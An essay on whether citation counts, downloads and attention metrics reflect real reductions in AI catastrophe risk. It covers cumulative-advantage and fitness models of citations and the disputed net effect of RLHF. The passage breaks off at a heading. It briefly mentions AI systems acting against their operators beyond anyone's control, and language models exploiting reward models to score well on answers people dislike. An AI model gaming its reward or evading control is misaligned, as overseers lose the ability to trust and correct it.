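# Whether citations and attention metrics track real reductions in AI risk

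## What citations, attention and risk reduction each measure

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it deals with ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. A smaller part deals with catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that acts against the people who run it and that nobody can stop. University groups, non-profit institutes and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) all do this research. Funders and employers need to know which of it matters, but reading all of it takes too long, so they look at indicators. These are countable things that people use as signs of a work's effect, such as citations, downloads and press coverage.

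*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. ETO defines the subject very broadly. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. But the distribution is very unequal, and a few works receive most of the citations and most of the attention. It is harder to find out whether those works also account for most of the reduction in risk, because citation and attention counts are a different kind of quantity from risk reduction.

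### The act behind each count

A citation records that one document lists another in its references. The usual argument for counting citations is that scientists cite to acknowledge what influenced them, so the count reflects influence on later research. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) traces this argument to the sociologist Robert Merton. On a rival theory, authors also cite to persuade, using respected papers to defend a claim or gain standing. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies and found support for both theories. Authors cite for scientific and non-scientific reasons, and only a small percentage of citations mark an important influence. Some citations are critical, though the share varies between studies. One of the 41 studies classed 3.4% of 496 passages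 citing the same management paper as critical, while another put 30% of 345 passages in engineering papers under "criticize". Citation databases count every citation equally, whether the citing author admires the work, attacks it or mentions it in passing.

*How to evaluate individual researchers working in the natural and life sciences* (2013) repeats Martin and Irvine's 1983 distinction between a paper's impact, importance and quality. Impact is the paper's actual influence on surrounding research at a given time, importance is its influence on the advance of knowledge, and quality is how well the authors did the research. Citations measure impact. A safety paper could score well on all three without changing the probability of a catastrophe.

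Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so comparisons often use age-adjusted citations, which are a paper's citations divided by the years since publication. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis of 521 safety papers and posts, lists 187 citations for a 2022 theoretical paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and 156 for a 2025 experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, both as of August 2026. The totals are close, but the older paper has gained some 40 to 50 citations a year and the newer one at least 95. Age also affects comparisons between countries. In ETO's *AI safety* tables for 2019 to 2024, articles with an American author average 48.1 citations and articles with an Indian author 13. But Indian output grew by 1,481% over those years, against 66% for American output, so most of the Indian articles are recent and at least part of the gap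 is due to age. Dividing by age is a crude correction because it assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate, so it favours papers in their first burst of attention over papers that people take up late.

A download means that a machine fetched a file, or sometimes only information about it. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, does not show download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that local caches lower the count, mirror sites can raise or lower it, scripts inflate it, and a much-downloaded project need not be good. An example query in the guide returns 26,190,085 downloads in 30 days for one testing tool, pytest, most of which must come from servers that reinstall it automatically. On Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models, every request to certain files counts as a download, even if it retrieves only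 information about the file, according to *Models Download Stats*. Repeat downloads by the same user also count.

A GitHub star records a click on a project's page. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* describes starring as a way to find a project again and to show appreciation to its maintainer. In *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) asked developers why they had starred a particular project. Of the 791 who replied, some with several reasons, 52.5% liked it, 51.1% wanted a bookmark, and 36.7% had used it or were using it. Most therefore did not report using the project. Yet 73% of those who answered a further question said they look at the number of stars before using a project or contributing to it.

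Attention metrics count news stories, social-media posts, views and forum votes. The best-known composite is the Altmetric Attention Score. According to Dimensions' *How is the Altmetric Attention Score calculated?*, news, blogs and policy papers weigh heavily in it and social media much less. A ministry's citation of a paper and a stranger's repost of its title both raise the score. Altmetric, the company that produces the score, states that the score does not measure research quality. Metrics Toolkit's *Altmetric Attention Score* advises evaluators against using it as a direct measure of any kind of research impact. It adds that outsiders cannot fully audit the score because the weights depend on unpublished tiers that the company assigns to its sources.

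Uptake is the use of a result, rather than just its mention, by those who build or govern AI. For example, a developer might train its next model with a published method, or a legislature might write a proposed test into law. Uptake is not counted automatically, so someone has to look for evidence of it in technical reports, company policies and statutes, and much of what developers do never appears there.

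### Why nobody can read risk reduction off the world

Risk reduction is how much a work lowers the probability or severity of an AI catastrophe, compared with what would have happened without it. If p₁ and s₁ are the probability and severity with the work, and p₀ and s₀ are the probability and severity without it, the risk reduction is p₀s₀ − p₁s₁. The LessWrong post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* offers a unit for the probability part, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. A paper that lowered the probability from 10% to 9.9% would have averted 1,000 microdooms.

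How much credit a piece of work deserves for reducing risk depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. If a second group was about to publish the same method, the first group only made it available six months sooner, however many citations it collects. Bibliometricians have started to estimate counterfactuals within the literature. *CausalCite* (2023) estimates a paper's effect on its follow-up papers by comparing them with a weighted average of papers with similar texts. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in citations connected with a topic to the change in citations unconnected with it. It estimates that the effect of deep learning is 3.1 times that of interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. Both methods measure effects only on other research,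 and both need many comparable cases, which exist for papers but not for the history of AI as a whole.

Safety research can also increase risk. It can have a capability side effect, meaning that it increases AI capabilities (what a system can do, as distinct from how safely it does it) or speeds up their development. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the models easier to sell, which funds stronger ones. A safety test that misses the real danger may do more harm the more popular it is, by reassuring people who would otherwise have been careful. Citation and download counts can't be negative, and an engineer who uses a method only to build a better product adds as much to them as one who uses it to prevent a disaster.

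Reductions in AI risk are also hard to observe because a catastrophe may come decades after the work meant to prevent it, or never. Researchers can test a vaccine on thousands of patients and count the infections, but they can't repeat history with and without a paper. Suppose again that a paper cuts the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe would happen with or without the paper, and in that case people couldn't tell from what they observed whether it helped.

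### Four links from a paper to a lower risk

Risk reduction can't be observed directly, so it helps to list the steps that lead to it. People must notice the work and use it. That use must change a system or a decision, as when a developer trains a model differently or a regulator blocks a release. Finally, the change must lower the risk. Each indicator corresponds to some point in this sequence.

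| Indicator | Act that it records | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | An author lists the work as a reference | Notice; in a minority of cases use, mostly by other researchers |
| Age-adjusted citations | The same act, per year since publication | The same |
| Downloads | A machine requests a file | Between notice and use |
| Repository stars | An account holder clicks a button | Notice, sometimes use |
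| News and social-media counts | A journalist or member of the public mentions, views or votes | Notice |
| Uptake | A developer or government puts the result to work | Use; also change, if the record describes what became different |

No indicator records whether a change lowered AI risk, so claims that it did must rest on argument, experiments with models, or peer judgement (assessment of a work by experts who have read it).

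A safety team inside a frontier developer can apply its own unpublished results to the next model without a single citation, download or star, so a low count is weak evidence of a small effect. The opposite case, in which a paper is often cited but does little to reduce risk, may be more common. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which gathered close to 4,000 papers, suggests that the vast majority of published papers come from people whose goal is citations from other academics and the jobs that follow, not lower odds of catastrophe. That is one person's impression, from a database grown out of 350 starting papers. If it is even half right, many citations in this field went to papers that contributed to other papers but had no effect beyond the literature.

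### Heavy tails in counts and in effects

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a small share of the items holds a large share of the total, though how large varies. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines what share of total output comes from the top 1% or 0.1%. A commenter there calculated this for several log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. When the natural logarithm has a variance of 0.01, the top 1% hold 1.28% of the total, and when the variance is 1, they hold 9.5%. Mathematicians call both distributions heavy-tailed, but a funder would gain much from finding the top 1% only in the second.

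Citation counts can be far more unequal than the quality of the papers they measure. Another commenter on *How much does performance differ between people?* describes citations as a winner-takes-most market, in which people cite the same paper even if it is not much better than the next best. Search results that display citation counts add to this inequality by steering what researchers read, according to Social Science Space's *Citation counts aren't necessarily a proxy for influence* (2022). This process, in which already popular work gains popularity faster regardless of its quality, is called cumulative advantage.

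An invented example shows how far citations can diverge from effect on risk. Suppose a paper's citations, C, are the product of its effect on risk, E, and its visibility, V, which covers everything else that draws citations, such as famous authors, a catchy title, good timing and luck. Each quantity is measured relative to the median paper, and the base-10 logarithms of E and V are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8. Because log C = log E + log V, the variances add to 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, so the standard deviation of log C is about 0.94. The correlation between log citations and log effect is then 0.5 / 0.94 ≈ 0.53.

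A paper two standard deviations above the average in log citations has a log count of 1.89, which is about 77 times the median citations (10^1.89). Its estimated log effect is 1.89 times the share of the variance that comes from effect (0.25 / 0.89 = 0.28), or 0.53. Papers with this many citations therefore have a median effect about 3.4 times the typical one (10^0.53), and roughly one in ten of them has an effect below the typical paper's. A funder who paid in proportion to citations would overpay for such papers by a factor of more than twenty.

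In this example, the top 1% of papers by citations receive about 44% of all citations but account for about 4% of the total effect. If every paper had the same effect and only visibility varied, the top 1% would still receive about 31% of citations. Citation counts would therefore be heavy-tailed whether or not papers differed in effect.

The gap depends on the assumed standard deviations. Swapping them raises the correlation to 0.85, and a paper with 77 times the median citations then has a median effect about 23 times the typical one. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth for AI safety, because nobody has measured the spread of effects. The example also favors citation counts by leaving out harmful work, since only positive effects have logarithms.

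Effects on risk may well be extremely unequal, because the four links multiply one another and products of several varying factors tend to have heavy tails. But figures for this inequality are usually assumptions. One model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that 10% of the people produce 90% of the impact, which implies that the average professional averts 286 microdooms, more than someone at the 90th percentile. The author calls the models "extremely naive and simple". Even if effects on risk were shown to be as unequal as citations, the most cited papers might not be the ones that reduce risk the most.

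### The case for counting

Counting still has a good deal going for it. It costs almost nothing next to the weeks that experts need to read and argue over a body of work. The data are largely public, so a critic can repeat the sum. An assessor who dislikes a rival or owes a friend a favour can shade a peer judgement without anyone noticing, whereas one person can hardly move a total that hundreds of citing authors produce. (A whole field can move it once careers depend on it. This is the Goodhart effect, the loss of an indicator's value once people are rewarded for raising it, and Ai2's *Making AI citations count with Asta* already raises the prospect of researchers writing to please AI tools that cite papers.)

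Citation counts also carry some information about quality. The sociologist Stephen Cole argued in 1992 that citations correlate highly with every other measure of quality that sociologists of science use, provided that "quality" means what other scientists find useful in their current work. Later evidence suggests a weaker link. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, compared field-adjusted citations with quality ratings for 87,739 articles assessed in the United Kingdom. The correlation was positive in every academic field but ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and no field had a citation threshold above which all articles were excellent. The invented example assumes a correlation of 0.53, slightly higher than in any of these fields, and it links citations to effect on risk, which is further removed from citations than quality is.

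The last argument is that averaging over many papers cancels some of the noise. Suppose that, in the example, one institute's typical paper has twice the effect of another's. That is a gap of 0.30 on the log scale, which is too small to detect against the scatter of 0.94 when comparing one paper from each. With 100 papers from each institute, the difference between their average log counts has a standard error of only 0.13, so the gap is more than two standard errors. Counts may therefore be useful for comparing large bodies of work even when they are useless for ranking two papers. However, averaging cancels only errors that vary from paper to paper. If one institute is famous or works on a fashionable subject, all 100 of its papers gain from that, and averaging does not reduce the advantage.

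## Songs and duplicate papers: how much of a high count is luck

In the invented example, a paper's citations depended on its effect and its visibility, and the spread of each across papers was an assumption. These spreads are hard to measure because each paper has only one citation history. If a paper has 2,000 citations, nobody can rerun the years since it came out to see whether it would get 2,000 again or only 40. Luck here means the part of a count that would change if the same paper came out again under the same conditions.

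To estimate the role of luck without rerunning history, researchers can build a small market and run it several times, or look for the rare papers that were published twice. Others have written mathematical models of how citations accumulate and compared the results with real data.

### The same songs in eight markets

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment on a purpose-built music website. Its 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a site for teenagers, were offered 48 songs by unknown bands. A participant chose a song, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it. The site randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of bands and songs. The other eight, called "worlds", also saw how many times earlier participants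 in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world started from zero downloads.

This gave the researchers eight separate histories of the same songs, each with a comparable audience. They could also measure quality by each song's share of downloads in the group that chose without seeing download counts.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid, in a random order for each participant, and then with the songs in one column, the most downloaded on top. In both versions, inequality between songs was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was higher in the second version than in the first. Unpredictability, which they measured as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds, was higher too. Knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this unpredictability, because the worlds did not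 differ in either.

Quality still limited how a song could do. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs also had the least predictable market shares. A strong song was likely to finish near the top, but the size of its lead varied widely from world to world. If citations behave the same way, the most-cited papers are mostly decent, but the gaps between their citation counts are the least reliable part of the ranking.

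A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, turned the popularity ranking upside down and showed people the false counts, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

Social influence may be stronger or weaker in research than in the experiment. Salganik and colleagues expected it to be far stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising and critics play a part and people talk to each other. On the other hand, researchers have more reason to choose carefully than teenagers downloading songs, because building on a bad method can waste months. The experiment still undermines one common defence of citation counts. *The Science of Impact*, part of a book by the network scientists Dashun Wang and Albert-László Barabási, describes each additional citation as "acting as an independent endorsement". The endorsements are not independent when people can see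 the count before they choose, as they can in most literature searches.

### One paper in two journals

Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, studied real papers that appeared to have been published twice, which is close to seeing a paper's history run again. They searched Web of Science, a large citation database, for pairs of articles in different journals with exactly the same title, first author and number of references. They kept the 4,532 pairs whose journals had different impact factors (the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year). In about 80% of these pairs, the second copy appeared in the same year as the first or the year after.

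When the same paper appeared in two journals, the copy in the journal with the higher impact factor averaged 11.9 citations and the other copy 6.33. Adjusted for field and year, the averages were 1.04 and 0.63, where 1 is the world average. Among pairs in journals of the same discipline, the ratio of raw citations was largest in the social sciences, at 10.98 to 3.49, and mathematics had practically no gap. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from where it appeared. An author's fame or promotion on social media could presumably raise a paper's visibility similarly.

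The copy in the stronger journal had more citations on average, but it had fewer in about a third of the pairs that weren't tied. It had more in 1,977 pairs and fewer in 1,006. The other 1,549 pairs were tied, and in 914 of those neither copy had any citations.

There are reasons to be careful with the factor of two. Two different papers can share a title, a first author and a number of references, and Larivière and Gingras accept that their method lets in some false matches. An author who knows both versions of a duplicate paper will probably cite only one, and if that tends to be the one in the better-known journal, the gap overstates how much the journal raises an ordinary paper's citations. In a companion study, *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (2009), the same two researchers found that about one paper in 2,000 is a duplicate, and that duplicates tend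 to appear in journals with below-average impact factors and to receive fewer citations. The study that produced the factor of two therefore contains few of the most cited papers.

A factor of two is also small compared with the gap between the most cited papers and the median. In the invented example, a paper two standard deviations above the average had 77 times the median citations. Journals could explain a little of that gap, but most of it must have other causes.

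Larivière and Gingras reported averages, but the correlation between the logarithms of the two copies' counts would have been more useful. A high correlation would mean that most of a count comes from what the copies share, rather than from place and chance. In the invented example, copies with the same effect but independent visibility would have a correlation of 0.28, or 0.72 if the two standard deviations were swapped. Nobody could tell which of those two cases applies to AI safety papers. Even a high correlation would not show that content was responsible, since the copies also share an author, a title and a topic.

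### A heavy tail from identical papers

Neither study explains why a few papers get hundreds of times as many citations as the rest. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) offers an explanation that requires no differences between papers.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, began with a set of urns, each holding one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back with another red one and draws again if it is red, and moves to the next urn if it is black. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red, and 3/4 after two, so the chance of at least n reds is 1/(n + 1). Out of a million urns that all start the same, about half yield no reds and about 1,000 yield 999 or more.

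The physicist Mark Newman uses a more general form of the model for citations. Papers appear one at a time, and each cites m earlier papers on average. The chance that a citation goes to a given paper is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations the paper already has and r is a positive constant. Without r, a new paper could never get its first citation.

After n papers there have been about nm citations, so the weights k + r add up to about n(m + r). The next paper cites m earlier ones, and a paper with k citations receives an average of m(k + r) / [n(m + r)] of those citations.

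Let pₖ be the share of papers with exactly k citations. There are npₖ such papers, and together they can expect m(k + r)pₖ / (m + r) new citations, because n cancels. Each of these moves a paper out of the group with k citations and into the group with k + 1. In the same way, the group below sends up m(k − 1 + r)pₖ₋₁ / (m + r) papers. Once the shares have settled, the group must grow by pₖ papers whenever one new paper appears, since its size is npₖ. Therefore

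pₖ = [m / (m + r)] × [(k − 1 + r)pₖ₋₁ − (k + r)pₖ]

and, solving for the ratio of one share to the one before it,

pₖ / pₖ₋₁ = (k − 1 + r) / (k + 1 + r + r/m).

For large k this ratio is close to 1 − α/k, with α = 2 + r/m, so pₖ follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^−α. Because the ratio climbs towards 1, the tail thins out more and more slowly and very large counts remain possible. Under a bell curve, each further step into the tail is rarer than the last by a growing factor.

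Price set the constant at 1, as if publication were a paper's first citation. He predicted an exponent near 3 for citations collected over one year and measured 3.2 across 1.9 million papers. For citations collected over three months, he predicted about 6 and measured 5.3 in a much smaller sample counted by hand.

*The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008) tested the model on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks. The best fit had α = 2.28 and r = 6.38. With these values, an author is about 17 times as likely to cite a paper with 100 citations as one with none. In a very large collection, the top 1% of papers would have nearly half of all citations.

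In this model, the advantage belongs mostly to early papers. Authors in a new field have few papers to cite, so the first ones get a head start that compounds. In Newman's data, the first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations, the second 10% averaged 26, and the most recent 10% averaged 0.08. He remarked that someone who wants to be famous should write a modest paper in next year's hottest field rather than an outstanding one in this year's. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) applies a related model to papers on scale-free networks, in which the number of links per node follows a power law. The founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among later papers implied, and the model predicted 9.46 times as many.

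Luck makes much less difference between papers of the same age. For papers that appear a twentieth of the way through the sequence, Newman's solution gives an average of about 60 citations with a standard deviation of about 25. So with his fitted values, the model's heavy tail comes mostly from timing, and this luck adds only modestly to it. Whether good timing counts as luck is debatable. Newman thinks that whoever first draws attention to a problem deserves credit for it, even if later work corrects the details.

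This also suggests a better comparison than raw counts. Newman scored each paper by how many standard deviations its citation count was above the average for papers from around the same date. The most cited paper in the set, with 2,623 citations, scored 7.1, while a 2006 paper with 63 citations scored 7.2. Scores this high are far outside the model's range, and Newman found many more late papers with high counts than it predicts, so something other than age and compounding was raising their counts.

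The rule that authors favour papers in proportion to their existing citations has held up fairly well as a description. *Scale-free identity* (2024) lists four studies that found the relationship to be linear, as Price assumed. The cause is less clear. *Learning and the structure of citation networks* argues that scientists read the best-known papers and cite what they have read, rather than preferring well-cited papers as such. Copying references from other people's lists would have a similar result, because a much-cited paper is on more lists.

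A greater difficulty is that differences in quality could produce the same curve. Touwen, Bucur and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the mechanisms of network growth*, note that if papers differ in their inherent ability to attract citations, and these differences follow a power law, then citations follow a power law too, even without cumulative advantage. We therefore cannot infer the cause of the tail from its shape.

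### The reply from fitness

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, put the differences between papers back in. In their model, the chance that someone cites a paper at a given moment is proportional to three things multiplied together. One is the number of citations it already has, as in Price's model. Another is an ageing term, which rises and then fades as the paper's ideas pass into later work. The last is the paper's fitness, a number that belongs to it permanently. From this they derived the total number of citations after time t:

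c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

Here m is the average number of references per paper, set at 30, and λ is the paper's fitness relative to others. The immediacy μ determines how soon citations peak, and the longevity σ determines how slowly they fade. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. As Φ approaches 1, μ and σ drop out, so the lifetime total, 30 × (e^λ − 1), depends on fitness alone. A fitness of 1 gives about 52 citations, 2 gives 192 and 3 gives 573. Cumulative advantage thus turns modest differences in fitness into large differences in citations.

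The formula can be rewritten as a rate, in which a paper gains citations at any moment in proportion to the product of λ, the ageing term, and c + 30. This is Price's rule with a constant of 30. A larger constant reduces the effect of early luck. Two lucky citations to a new paper triple its chance of getting the next one in Price's version, where the constant is 1, but raise it by only 7% when the constant is 30.

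Wang and colleagues had good evidence that fitness captures something lasting. They took papers with a fitness of about 1 from three journals of very different standing, *Physical Review B*, *PNAS* and *Cell*. The *Cell* papers had more citations for the first few years, but by year 20 the groups had converged. Papers with equal counts in year two, however, later diverged. The team also fitted the formula to the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s, and 30 years after publication, 93.5% of the papers were within the predicted range.

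So the model can distinguish papers that gather citations slowly at first from papers that will never gather many, which raw counts and age-adjusted citations cannot do, but it can't separate quality from luck. Wang and colleagues say that they bypass a paper's intrinsic value and treat fitness as a measure of the community's response. They estimate fitness from citations, so anything that raises citations over the fitting period also raises fitness, including a famous author, a fashionable topic or a lucky first year.

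Suppose a duplicate paper ends up with 11.9 citations in one journal and 6.33 in the other. The formula then assigns the same text a fitness of 0.33 in the first journal and 0.19 in the second.

### What happened when others tested it

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and found implausible fitted values for 14.75% of papers, with a λ above 10, which would mean more than 660,000 lifetime citations. They reported that, overall, the model predicted long-term citations worse than a paper's short-term citations did. The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, in which a flexible formula follows the noise in a short record. They wrote that standard methods that penalise extreme values prevent this, and that the model beat the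 simple approach with or without these methods. Guo and Suo (2014), in another comment with the same title, claimed to have found a mathematical mistake in the derivation.

The longest test, *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021), followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and grouped them by the shape of their citation histories. Trained on the first ten years, the formula predicted later citations very well for two groups that made up 71.5% of the papers. It failed for a group of 374 papers (8%) whose citations took off about 20 years after publication. Each had about a 60% chance of being among the most cited tenth of the sample, but two years after publication their citation counts did not distinguish them from the other papers.

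That is evidence against fitness as a forecasting tool, but also against the simplest explanation based on luck, that a lucky start decides everything. If it did, early counts would identify the eventual winners, and in this sample they did not. Later events raised those papers' counts. Readers may finally have recognised their worth, or the field may have moved in their direction for unrelated reasons. All the AI safety articles that ETO counted date from 2018 or later, so none has yet completed the ten-year training period that was too short here.

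To study which mechanisms are present in real citation networks, Touwen and colleagues simulated 6,733 networks using nine combinations of fitness, ageing and cumulative advantage. They trained a classifier to tell the combinations apart, which it did with about 98% accuracy, and then applied it to real citation data from eight fields. With one way of summarising the data, the classifier detected all three mechanisms in most fields, but with another it often detected ageing and cumulative advantage without fitness. It never detected all three in sociology. If the choice of summary can change whether fitness is detected, citation records alone are weak evidence about how much papers differ.

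Some recent models quantify luck directly. *The Price-Pareto growth model of networks with community structure* (2025) builds on a model that splits citations into accidental ones and preferential ones, which favour papers that are already well cited. That earlier model describes an author's record by productivity, total impact and how lucky the author has been so far. *Exploring the dynamics of external and self-citations* (2025) fits a similar mixture of uniformly random and preferential citing to individual authors, but notes that the mixing parameter is not a simple scale from one to the other. A model with only these two terms does not account for quality, so if a paper is cited steadily because it is useful, the fit has to attribute those citations to chance or popularity.

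### Whether anyone has tried this on AI papers

To separate quality from luck in high counts, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the counts. The music market had such a measure and eight histories to compare, so it comes closest to separating the two, though only for teenagers choosing songs. Comparing duplicate papers holds quality fixed without measuring it, and gives an estimate of the effect of one source of visibility. Price's model assumes that quality doesn't vary, so it shows only how much inequality could arise without differences in quality. The fitness model estimates quality from the counts, so its estimate includes any luck that lasts through the fitting period.

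For AI, people have mostly tried the last approach, and on models more than on papers. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) applied the fitness formula to AI models that anyone can download, counting the modified versions people built from each one. Only 52 of 4,121 models (1.26%) accounted for 80% of the modified versions, and 249 of 714,018 accounted for 80% of downloads. The formula fitted most models well, but some had an estimated fitness of 100,000 or more, which is meaningless in a formula that uses fitness as an exponent. From 20 days of data on one popular model, DeepSeek-R1, they forecast 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. They also found that adoption depended on which company had released a model, so their fitness values partly measure brand.

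For papers, *CausalCite* comes closest, since it estimates a paper's effect on its follow-up work and was tested on AI papers. The average computer vision paper has many more citations than the average language processing paper, yet *CausalCite* gives the two fields similar scores, so some of the gap in raw counts probably reflects each field's size and habits. But *CausalCite* still measures success by the follow-up papers' citations, which luck can also affect. *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications* (2024) instead estimates a paper's quality from citation data without using information about its authors and journal. This removes the effect of prestige, but also any real evidence about the work that a good author's record provides.

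Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of the music market experiment for AI papers, although it would not be hard to run. A website that lists new preprints could randomly divide its visitors into groups, show one group no counts, and show each of the others only the counts from its own members. Comparing the groups would give the twin correlation that the duplicate study lacks. The group without counts would show which papers AI researchers pick when they cannot see what is popular.

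## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: highly cited research whose net effect is disputed

Luck can inflate a paper's citation count, but even a paper that deserves its citations as research may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce. Critics say this of work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. The researchers who developed RLHF worried about dangerous AI and saw it as a first step towards controlling stronger systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and safety researchers still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

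### How comparisons train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it good at continuing documents, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in that text. RLHF changes this behaviour in three steps.

In the first step, a person reads a prompt and two answers from the model, and picks the better one. This is easier than writing a good answer or giving a mark out of ten.

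In the second, the developer fits another neural network, the reward model, to these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two answers have the same r, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

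In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model only imitates human choices, and a model that chases its score for long enough finds answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, and maximise

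r − β × ln(q / q₀)

Here q is the model's current probability of giving an answer, q₀ is the original model's probability of giving it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 1.15 points.

These steps are not specific to safety. The model learns to give the kinds of answers that the people comparing them favour, whether those are refusals to explain how to make a poison, clear recipes or good jokes.

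### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, the researcher most closely associated with the method, had written about it since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to control an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought this would take an impractical amount of human labour. At OpenAI in 2017 he considered replacing the people with a program that simulated their judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. The resulting paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), describes training simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons of its behaviour, which took a person less than an hour.

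Applying the method to language took longer. A 2017 prototype was too weak to be worth scaling up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to train language models on human feedback, and it finished its first project in 2019. A follow-up under Christiano made the method look ready for products, and a team that Ryan Lowe came to lead used it in one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described that work and introduced InstructGPT. The team first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, on answers that people had written, and then applied the three steps. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

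ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, also traces it to WebGPT in his essay *What just happened?* (2026). WebGPT, which John Schulman's team at OpenAI was building in 2021, let GPT models browse the web to answer questions. Several safety researchers joined the project, apparently because they thought a model that can look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone from around the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

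Other researchers cite this work heavily. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four papers that they considered canonical, using a threshold of 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. Two are the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper. The other two describe early work on a helpful and harmless assistant at Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Each of the four has more than 35 times the average of 28 citations that ETO found for safety articles.

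### What authors cite it for

An author may cite these papers because RLHF made a product more pleasant to use, because it stopped a model from giving dangerous advice, or because papers on language models are expected to mention RLHF in their introductions.

Bibliometricians classify citations by purpose by labelling the sentence around each reference, either by hand or with a program trained on hand-labelled examples. A common scheme has three labels, for background, method and comparison of results, and Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for papers, applies similar labels automatically. The scheme can separate a team that trained a model with RLHF from an author who mentions it in passing, but it gives the same "method" label to a team that used RLHF to make a model refuse questions about nerve gas and a team that used it to make a model funnier.

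I know of no classification that makes this further distinction for alignment papers. The closest substitute is a study of how citing papers treat human values.

Smart and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of the four and concern "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems follow human values. They found 576, sorted them by Google Scholar citations, discarded those that used the term only in passing, and kept 94 for close reading. The search left out most papers that cite RLHF only to build a better chatbot, which should have tilted the sample towards safety. Even so, 79% of the 94 neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. One paper listed being concise, humorous, sycophantic, creative and uplifting among the preferences to train for. A few papers treated alignment as a step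 towards building superintelligence, and others as a way to prevent a catastrophe. Some used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers to train or test a model, while others only named helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as a guiding principle.

These citations are hard to sort into safety and usefulness because helpfulness is close to product quality, harmlessness is closer to safety, and one paper often covers both. Readers also disagree about a paper's aims. Two annotators read each of the 94 papers, and Smart and colleagues report an average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average 70%. On whether a paper holds that AI should follow human values, the annotators agreed 57% of the time, little better than chance. Classifying the citations by purpose would need clearer questions and probably a label for "both".

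### A few days or ten billion dollars

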